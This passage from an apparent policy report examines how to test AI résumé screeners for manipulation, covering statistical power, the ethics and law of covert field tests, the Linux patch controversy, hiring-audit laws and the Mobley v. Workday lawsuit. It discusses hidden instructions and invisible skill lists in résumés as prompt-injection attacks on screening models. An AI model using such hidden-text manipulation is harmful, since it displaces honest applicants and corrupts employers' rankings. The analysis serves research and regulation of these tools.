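When companies are tested individually, the effect at a susceptible company is not diluted by the others. If the text raised callbacks there by 6 percentage points and 12% of pairs were discordant, about 260 pairs would be enough to test one company chosen in advance. Kline and colleagues aimed for 500 pairs per company. Searching all 108 companies with a Bonferroni correction would take about 625 pairs at each, before any allowance for clustering. Kline and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate instead, which is less strict.

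### Why finding no effect does not show robustness

Suppose a study sends 1,000 pairs, 6% are discordant, and the two versions get the same number of callbacks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in callback rates is about plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. If 10% of employers have a susceptible screener and recruiters call back 30% of the applicants who pass, a 1.5-point effect on callbacks corresponds to a 50-point effect on passing the screen at those employers. The result would therefore be consistent with software that was extremely easy to manipulate.

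Significant estimates from underpowered studies are probably too large, according to EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide for social scientists. If the true effect were 0.6 points, a study of 1,000 pairs would have about a 12% chance of finding a significant effect, and any significant estimate would be at least two and a half times the true effect.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If 15% of ordinary applications got a callback, and recruiters at 4% of employers found the hidden text and rejected the applicant, the callback rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points. That would offset the entire benefit in the example. The average effect would be zero even though the text changed the outcome at some employers, and a larger sample would only estimate that zero more precisely.

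To support a claim of robustness, a study has to rule out effects large enough to matter. Under the same assumptions about employers and recruiters, ruling out a screening effect of more than 5 points requires a margin of error of 0.15 points on callbacks, which takes more than 100,000 pairs. An employer testing its own model directly could rule out the same effect with about 92 pairs, if the model's answers also differed in 6% of pairs and the average gap was zero.

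## The ethics and legality of testing employers without their knowledge

A covert field test large enough to detect a modest effect would deceive thousands of employers. Economists have long defended such deception when the aim is to detect discrimination. Their arguments also apply fairly well to rewording a résumé, but many of them fail when an application contains text meant to change how an employer's software behaves.

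### Why researchers deceive employers

Research ethics normally requires participants' consent. Consent is "absolutely essential" under the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments, and social scientists later adopted similar rules. Researchers running a correspondence study can't ask employers for consent, because employers who know they are being tested may treat the applicants differently.

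Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, argue that deceiving employers is justified because markets are already full of untruths, discrimination does serious social harm, and no other method is as accurate or transparent. They object to deceiving the testers whom some researchers send to employers in person, because it is unnecessary and could harm the testers. Their point about dishonest markets is the weakest, because other people's lies don't entitle a researcher to mislead an honest employer.

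*Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) reviews this debate and cites three further arguments that Frank Bovenkerk made in 1992: hiring is not a private matter, and discrimination in it is illegal; a careful experiment does employers almost no harm; and researchers observe only normal decisions, without enticing anyone to act differently.

The obvious objection to these experiments is that they take up recruiters' time. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, complained in 1998 that testers made innocent businesses waste resources. Researchers usually limit the burden by contacting each company once, sending two or three applications and declining interviews quickly. Kline and colleagues aimed for far more, 1,000 applications per company. At a minute per application, recruiters would spend 436 hours on the 13,080 pairs in the earlier example,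 but only two minutes on each vacancy.

Real applicants can lose interviews because of the test. If both versions of Carver's application reach a ten-place shortlist, two real people miss out. Declining the interviews helps them only if the recruiter goes back to the remaining applications.

### What ethics boards have decided

In the US, a university's review board can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The researchers must also inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate. According to Zschirnt, the sociologist Devah Pager argued that audits of discrimination can meet all these conditions.

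Some boards never reach that question because they decide that the study is not human-subjects research. The boards at Auburn University and the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse ruled this way on the 2016–17 audit by Braun and colleagues. The researchers still agreed not to name the audited organisations, or the universities and employers listed on the résumés. Braun and colleagues do not give the boards' reasons, but US rules cover research that gathers information about living individuals, and a board may regard a callback as information about an organisation. Such a ruling means that the rules don't apply, not that the board found the study harmless.

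Swedish authorities were stricter at first. In the 1990s, the national research council's ethics committee considered two proposals for correspondence studies. Rolf Nygren, a law professor on the committee, concluded that the risks to an employer's reputation and finances made the studies unacceptable, and they did not go ahead. Norwegian researchers assumed they would get the same answer and did not apply for funding. Sweden passed a new discrimination law in 2003, and by 2006 an ethics board had approved a similar study.

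Norway's national research ethics committee approved a field experiment that tested employers without their knowledge in 2009, on three conditions. The researchers had to limit the test to the early stages of hiring, record nothing specific about individual recruiters, and get consent for any follow-up interviews.

Zschirnt concludes that ethics committees have accepted the method in every country where researchers have used it. But researchers who expect a refusal may never apply, as happened in Norway, so this record may overstate how willing committees are to approve it. Decisions also vary between committees. *Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research* (2022) describes four national teams that proposed the same experiment on politicians and received three different ethical evaluations.

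Zschirnt seems to have become slightly more cautious. The 2016 paper concluded that a careful correspondence study does not violate research ethics, but *Research ethics in correspondence testing* (Zschirnt, 2019) claims only that such a study can meet most of the requirements.

### Where the defence fails for manipulated applications

Employers that discriminate break the law and harm applicants, but an employer whose software is easy to manipulate is usually a victim. Researchers testing for manipulability therefore can't rely on part of Bovenkerk's answer to the charge of entrapment, which was that discriminating employers probably break the law more than researchers do.

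The public still has an interest in the results, because honest applicants lose places to people who cheat, and they have no way to find out. But only about 1% of the hireEZ résumés contained hidden text, so the total harm is probably much smaller now than the harm from discrimination. The public interest would grow if more applicants hid text.

The claim that researchers observe only normal decisions is true of AI rewriting and visible keywords, which recruiters see every day. It isn't true of instruction injection, which is meant to make the software depart from the employer's normal procedure. Hidden skills fall in between, because the software follows its normal procedure but uses false information that the recruiter can't see. If either trick works, it pushes real applicants down the ranking, and the altered file may stay in the employer's database and affect later searches.

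The argument that no gentler method would work is also much weaker for software. People may hide their prejudices when they know someone is watching, but software responds the same way whether or not its owner has agreed to a test, as long as nobody changes the settings. Researchers can therefore study the software with a willing employer, or post their own job listings as Privacy International did. They need a covert test only to learn how often manipulation leads to callbacks across employers who haven't volunteered.

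Covert tests also differ in how much they deceive. Landgrave (2021) points out that correspondence studies of politicians mislead their subjects about identity, activity and motivation, and create unnecessary work. The paper reports a field experiment with state legislative offices that tried a less deceptive design. A researcher studying AI rewriting could likewise randomise the text of applications from real job seekers who consent. That would deceive employers much less than inventing applicants.

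The size of the study also matters ethically. Swedish law, as Zschirnt describes it, allows research without consent only if it is important to society, impossible by other means and of high quality. A covert test with 1,000 pairs would impose on 1,000 employers and would probably fail the last condition, because it would be too small to give a clear answer.

Telling employers about the test afterwards makes more sense in an audit for manipulability than in a study of discrimination. A German team that tested for discrimination against applicants with Turkish names decided not to tell employers, arguing that this would not help future applicants, could cause trouble for the staff involved and might make the method too well known. An employer that learns its software follows hidden instructions can fix the software and check whether a real applicant should be reconsidered.

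### Flawed patches sent to Linux maintainers

A 2020 experiment on Linux, the open-source operating system, raised many of the same issues. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could get Linux's code reviewers to accept a change that contained a security flaw. They used two anonymous email addresses to submit small patches that appeared to fix minor problems.

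The programme committee of the security conference that accepted their paper counted five patches in its statement (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three contained flaws, one was valid and one was unrelated to the study. The maintainers accepted the valid patch and none of the flawed ones, although not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws.

The conference's reviewers ranked the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned an ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. After critics objected in November 2020, the conference chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's review board. The board decided the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

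The committee reviewed the study again the following spring and found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. It also concluded that the study violated the Menlo Report, the US ethical guidelines for computing research. It argued that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on a retraction.

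In *An open letter to the Linux community*, Lu (2021) apologised for wasting reviewers' effort and explained that the research team had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches. Correspondence studies avoid asking for consent for the same reason. One person who replied on the mailing list thanked the team and argued that a warning would have kept the weakness hidden. Another pointed out that some reviewers do this work in their spare time in the evening.

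The harm went well beyond the time developers spent reading three bad patches. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), Linux developers banned the university from contributing, and the university suspended the research. Developers then rechecked the university's earlier contributions, including 190 patches that Lu and colleagues said had nothing to do with the experiment. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the official report had thanked for this work. Employers who discovered a covert manipulation test might similarly start to distrust real applicants or refuse to work with other researchers.

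A flaw in Linux could endanger everyone who uses it, so a bad patch from the Minnesota researchers could have done far more harm than a misleading résumé. But they could have withdrawn the patch before it reached users. A researcher who sends a manipulated résumé usually can't tell which real applicant lost a place, let alone give it back.

The case also shows that a ruling like the one on the 2016–17 audit provides little protection. In response to the case, the conference planned an ethics committee that could reject papers even if a university board had approved the research.

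### US computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer crime, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Many websites' terms of service ban false information, so researchers worried that creating a fictitious applicant could be a crime.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and post fictitious jobs, which would have let them study the ranking software without sending applications to real employers. A federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Because the planned research was therefore not criminal, the court dismissed the case as moot. The ruling does not bind other courts.

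The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for a bad purpose is not enough. The Court left open whether contracts and policies can make part of a computer off limits, or whether only technical barriers count. In 2022, the Justice Department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring websites was not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

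These decisions about access make an ordinary correspondence study fairly safe from federal prosecution. But another part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that a hidden instruction does this when it corrupts a ranking. The researcher could reply that the employer invited the upload and that a mistaken score is not damage. No court appears to have settled the question for a job application, and the legal risk is clearly higher for a hidden instruction than for a changed name.

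The Justice Department's 2022 policy also directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must design their work to avoid harming individuals and the public. They would have difficulty claiming this for a test that might keep real applicants from getting interviews. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions.

### Contracts, testers and copyright

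Breaking a website's terms can still be a breach of contract, and the company can close the account. Email accounts for fictitious applicants can pose the same problem. When Zschirnt checked, Yahoo and Microsoft required new users to give accurate information. Zschirnt knew of no legal trouble from giving false details, and David Neumark's team avoided the issue in a California study by setting up its own email service.

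Online application forms often require applicants to confirm that everything they entered is true. Zschirnt knew of only two correspondence studies that had used such forms by 2016. A study of screening software could hardly avoid them, so its researchers would have to make an explicit false statement to each employer.

Courts have been fairly sympathetic to testers who look for discrimination. The Supreme Court allowed a housing tester to sue in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). In 1994, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected individual employment testers' claims but let the organisation that sent them sue. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court in Chicago let employment testers sue under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

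These rulings are about who can sue an employer, and they do not protect researchers from an employer's lawsuit. They also concern real people who encountered discrimination, whereas a fictitious applicant can't sue and a manipulation test gives nobody a discrimination claim. The rulings support the moral argument for covert research only insofar as they show that courts will tolerate deception to enforce civil rights law.

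Copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks on software, with exemptions that the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years. In October 2024, the Librarian refused an exemption for research on bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came from the platforms' control over their own services rather than from the ban on bypassing locks. The refusal could affect a researcher who wants to get around the protections on a vendor's model, but it hardly matters to one who uploads a résumé through the normal form.

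### Germany and the UK

The most detailed legal advice Zschirnt found comes from Germany, where lawyers reviewed the study of applicants with Turkish names before it began. They concluded that it would not be fraud, because the researchers sought no unlawful gain, and that employers were unlikely to win compensation for lost time. They even accepted invented school certificates, as long as these were recognisable as photocopies. Data-protection law did not apply if the researchers anonymised their data and drew no conclusions about individuals.

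That advice dates from 2013, before the EU's current data-protection rules took effect, and it does not cover text meant to influence software. It is a good guide for testing names or honest rewriting, but not for testing hidden instructions.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act on a computer with intent to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data. This offence fits a hidden instruction more closely than the American rules on access do, though an employer that invites applications has authorised at least the upload. Parliament passed the Act without a general defence for research. In December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was considering one for security experts who find and report vulnerabilities. Such a defence might not cover a study that measures callbacks instead of reporting a flaw.

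### Proposals to protect good-faith testing

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for independent AI testing. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. This would suit a researcher who tests a chatbot directly, because the developer that makes the promise also controls the account.

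Hiring involves more parties. Carver's application might pass through a jobs website, the freight company's tracking system and another developer's model, and a promise from one company would not bind the others. None of these companies could consent for the other applicants either. A safe harbour would therefore work best for tests with fictitious jobs and applicants, like those planned in *Sandvig*, because no real applicant can lose a place in them.

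### Publishing results that applicants could copy

Laboratory researchers already have to decide how much to reveal about manipulation. Baxi and colleagues acknowledge that their results could encourage more applicants to manipulate screening tools. They did not search for wording more effective than their two short sentences, but they printed both and released their code. Their finding that manipulation works best when it is rare is as useful to applicants as to employers.

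Barach released examples of hidden instructions because nobody can check a defence without something to test it on. The examples are generic and already in circulation, and the project rejects contributions that add an attack without a defence or a measurement. Barach also used invented résumés to avoid publishing personal data.

A field test would need stricter limits on what researchers publish. Applicants could copy any wording that had raised callbacks at real companies, and a list of susceptible employers would show them where to use it. Researchers could publish the average effect and the kind of text they used, but share the exact wording only with the affected employers and vendors until those companies had fixed the problem. Until then, however, other researchers could not fully check the result.

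## Laws that require audits of hiring tools

Covert tests are hard to justify partly because a law could produce some of the same information openly by requiring employers or vendors to test their own software. Several jurisdictions already require some kind of test, but mainly to address discrimination. None of the laws discussed here expressly requires anyone to check whether hidden or reworded text in a résumé changes the outcome. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027.

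### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer must make sure it took place. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

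The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. Suppose the freight company's tool passes 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. Men are the most-selected group, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If the tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. It does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

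Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool, but it has given rejected applicants a reason to sue under other laws. The usual warning level of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule", a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for spotting possible discrimination.

Many tools fall outside the law. DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that the tool needs no audit. Tools that search a database for people who have not applied for the job are also exempt.

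### Why the ratio would miss manipulation

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the freight company, and ten people in each group hide text that always gets them through. Five of the ten men and four of the ten women would have passed anyway, so the tool passes 505 men instead of 500 and 406 women instead of 400. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's rises from 0.800 to 406/505, or about 0.804.

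No auditor would notice this change, because with 1,000 applicants in each group, the margin of error on the ratio is about 0.08 either way, 20 times the size of the change. The result is the same if the company has a fixed number of places, because the successful manipulators displace honest men and women in proportion to their usual selection rates.

More manipulation would not necessarily look worse. If a share *m* of each group hides text that always works, and the ordinary selection rates are *s*₁ for men and *s*₂ for women, the ratio becomes

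[*s*₂ + *m*(1 − *s*₂)] / [*s*₁ + *m*(1 − *s*₁)].

When *m* is 20%, the ratio in the example rises to 0.87, and when everyone manipulates the tool, it reaches 1. A screener that accepted anyone who hid the right text could therefore look fairer each year as more applicants hid it. The ratio would fall only if the favoured group manipulated the tool more than the other group, and the auditor would then probably interpret the fall as bias.

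The auditor is unlikely to find the cause of a disparity between groups, because the calculation requires only each applicant's sex, race and result, and the auditor doesn't have to read any résumés. Local Law 144 also doesn't require paired tests like the one by Gao and colleagues, which would separate bias in the tool from real differences between the groups' qualifications.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

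In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Some employers without a posted audit may have broken the law, but others may not have used a covered tool, and an outsider can't tell which. The title refers to this uncertainty. More audits have appeared since, and at least 116 were public by early November 2024.

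The published ratios are probably better than they would be if employers had to publish every result. An employer that gets a bad result can avoid publishing it by dropping the tool, or by deciding that its recruiters don't rely on the score enough for the law to apply. Publishing a low ratio could lead to a lawsuit, and employers have rarely faced any consequence for a missing audit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If each was at a different company, more than half of the 32 may have broken the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller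 called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

DCWP had relied mostly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in the two years. This is unsurprising, since applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Complaints would be an even worse way to find manipulable tools, because only the applicants who hid text would know about it.

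DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that New York City's DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If it follows through, the penalties could become serious, since they can reach $1,500 per violation and each day counts as a separate violation. Stricter enforcement would produce more impact ratios, but it would reveal nothing more about manipulation unless the city also changed what auditors measure.

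### The EU's rules on robustness

The EU's AI Act treats software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the tool. Before selling the tool, the provider must assess its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. For hiring tools, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside auditor.

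Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Providers must also protect them, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden instruction in a résumé fits this description well. A provider that had never considered hidden text would struggle to argue that it had met the requirement, especially now that researchers have found such text in real applications.

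Article 15 fits the other kinds of manipulation less neatly. A model that credits hidden skills is doing its normal task, and an AI-polished cover letter is hardly an attack. If a tool gives higher scores to machine-written prose, the better argument is that it is inaccurate, because it measures style instead of suitability. Article 15 also refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a provider might argue that an applicant is not one because the employer invited them to submit a résumé. This argument seems weak, because an invitation to apply is not permission to alter the ranking.

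The Act does not specify how many manipulated résumés a tool may accept and still count as robust. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, cites the delay of these standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The duties for hiring tools were originally due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

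Tools on the market before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors update their products often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption, but a vendor could argue for years about whether an update was significant.

The Act may also leave a gap at the parsing stage, where hidden skills enter an applicant's profile. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the high-risk rules. The Act's introduction gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example, and a stand-alone résumé parser does this. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it should not protect a product that both parses and ranks résumés.

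Testing under the European rules may produce evidence about manipulation, but few people outside the provider will see the results. The provider must state the tool's levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in its instructions to employers, and authorities can demand the technical documents. Providers must also register high-risk tools in an EU database, but applicants have no general right to read the robustness tests. New York's law does make a number public, but the number doesn't measure manipulation.

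Two further provisions of the Digital Omnibus affect testing. One lets employers as well as providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A test for manipulability doesn't need such data, because it compares versions of one application. The other provision concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. It confirms that a product meeting that act's security requirements also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the product's official declaration covers those requirements. The declaration would not show whether the tool is accurate or robust.

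### American state rules

Most American states that regulate AI in hiring prohibit discrimination, require notices, or ask for a broad risk assessment, rather than requiring a bias audit like New York City's. The table compares five sets of rules, none of which expressly mentions manipulation by applicants.

| Rule | Who must test | What the rule is concerned with | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
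| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Nobody | Discriminatory effects | No test to report |
| California civil-rights rules | Nobody, but testing can help a defence | Discriminatory effects | The court or agency, if there is a claim |
| California privacy rules | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Risks to privacy, weighed against benefits | The state privacy agency |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Employers, with information from developers | Risk of discrimination | The attorney general, on request |
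| Connecticut SB 5 | Nobody | Liability for discrimination | No test to report |

The Illinois changes took effect on 1 January 2026. They require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). They also prohibit using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. An older Illinois law requires employers that rely only on AI analysis of video interviews to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and don't advance. These data are much like New York's but cover only video interview tools.

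California has two sets of rules. The first, civil-rights regulations in force since October 2025, applies existing discrimination law to automated systems and requires employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did, how good the test was and how they responded to the result.

California's privacy regulations require covered businesses to assess the risks before using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. From January 2027, these businesses must also notify people and, with exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies to hiring tools that assess a person's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant could argue that a screener doesn't work for its purpose if a hidden sentence can put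 an unqualified person at the top. No regulator appears to have adopted this reading, but it fits this wording better than it would fit a rule that tested only for discrimination.

The privacy rules also apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A recruiter who reads ten of 64 applications has made a human decision about those ten. People are likely to dispute whether the software alone rejected the other 54.

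Colorado passed the broadest state law in 2024. It required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and most employers to assess each system every year. Each assessment had to describe how the employer measured the system's performance and what limitations it knew about, so an employer that knew its screener followed hidden instructions would have had to consider including that. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected to the cost. In 2026 they moved to replace it with a narrower law that relies on notices, explanations and human review, with a planned start in January 2027. Without the yearly assessments, employers would have less reason to look for such weaknesses.

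Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This gives employers there a reason to test their hiring tools, even though the law doesn't require it.

### A duty to audit and a duty not to discriminate

A New York employer that publishes a very poor impact ratio has met its duty to audit but may still be liable for discrimination. Illinois does not require audits, so an employer there can use a fair tool without ever auditing it, as long as it gives the required notice.

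Federal law prohibits discrimination in hiring but does not require employers to audit their hiring tools. Under Title VII, applicants can bring a disparate impact claim against a practice that seems neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

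Evidence that a hiring tool can be manipulated could weaken an employer's defence, but only after applicants have shown that the tool excludes a protected group. For example, if the employer says its screener identifies qualified payroll specialists, the applicants could respond by showing that a hidden list of skills raises anyone's score. Discrimination law gives honest applicants no claim if a manipulable tool harms those of every group equally.

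An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, so they are now less likely to bring such cases. Even before the order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, had not sued any employer over its use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Private lawsuits and state enforcement therefore matter more.

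The federal government has also tried to limit the state rules. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so employers have to follow the state rules unless Congress or a court overrides them. A federal law that overrode only rules written for AI might remove duties to audit while leaving ordinary discrimination law in place.

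### The UK regulator's audits

The UK has no equivalent of Local Law 144, but its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can inspect how companies use personal data. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers and suppliers of AI recruitment tools with their agreement. In November 2024, it published a summary with almost 300 recommendations. The companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

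Because the ICO examined how the tools worked and not only their results, it found problems that an impact ratio would not reveal. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names, often without their knowledge, and some collected far more personal information than they needed.

An inspection like this could also show whether a tool extracts invisible text and passes it to a model, which outsiders cannot see. UK data-protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and secure, so the regulator would have some basis for checking this. But the ICO's summary covered mainly fairness, privacy and transparency, and did not report how the tools responded to manipulated résumés. It also did not name the companies, so an employer could not use it to choose a safer product.

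The companies volunteered, so the worst suppliers were probably less likely to take part. But inspecting one widely used product could answer a question that would otherwise require a covert test with thousands of applications.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A major American lawsuit over AI hiring tools concerns Workday, whose software employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this, and no court has decided whether it is true.

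The first dispute was whether applicants could sue a software vendor that was not their prospective employer. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an agent of its customers if they had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). Local Law 144, by contrast, places its duties on the employer, not the vendor.

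In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim against Workday. Workday later argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive notes, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse the decision.

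The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Lin allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The ruling has three consequences for other vendors:

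- A vendor can be directly liable for its own part in screening, even if nobody establishes that its customer is liable.
- Applicants who live outside California may be able to rely on the state's law when the vendor's conduct took place there.
- A disability claim can rest on indirect clues, such as gaps in employment that suggest medical leave.

Lin also dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not received permission to add them. In the ruling, Lin decided only which claims could continue and did not assess any evidence that the tools discriminate.

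The plaintiffs asked the court in September to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed certification and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that employers choose which features to switch on, that recruiters make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

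### What a lawsuit can uncover

Lawsuits give outsiders powers that an audit law usually doesn't. *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the court in that case ordered Workday to hand over a list of the companies that use its AI hiring tools. A Workday witness also testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

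According to the November filings, 112 of the roughly 600 employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' declarations, or about 18%, had switched on one of the disputed AI features. All of these employers used the same recruiting software. The figure may not be typical, because the plaintiffs chose where to apply, and some of the features may not involve a language model. But it suggests that an experimenter who knew which software an employer had bought would still not know whether any AI ranked the applications.

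Workday uses the same comparison to argue that its features did no harm, because the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence, since people joined the case because employers had rejected them and would report mostly rejections whatever the software did. A fair comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, and preferably random assignment of the features.

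On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also noted that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant records either, because it had no legal right to demand them. It did have to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

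A lawsuit can therefore reveal how employers configured a product, while the company's most relevant test results stay secret. A public audit under Local Law 144 gives a result but very little information about how the tool reached it. Neither will reveal manipulability unless somebody asks about it. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have little reason to ask, although Workday's defence touches on the subject. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools use only the qualifications listed in an application, which they compare with the employer's requirements. That may help against a claim of direct discrimination, but it also makes the tools an obvious target for applicants who list false qualifications.

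A second case relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which is concerned with accuracy. Job applicants sued Eightfold under the act in January 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. They argue that the company's candidate rankings are in effect credit reports, which would give applicants the right to see and correct the information. If they win, Carver could find out whether a parser had dropped her payroll experience. The law would be less useful against a competitor's hidden text, because it gives people rights only over reports about themselves.

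*AI Prompt Injections*, from the law firm Mintz, advises employers to test regularly for "biased or manipulated outcomes" and record the results, but it cites no law that requires this. After the May ruling, an employer that runs these tests through its lawyers to get legal advice may be able to withhold the results from the applicants who lost places.
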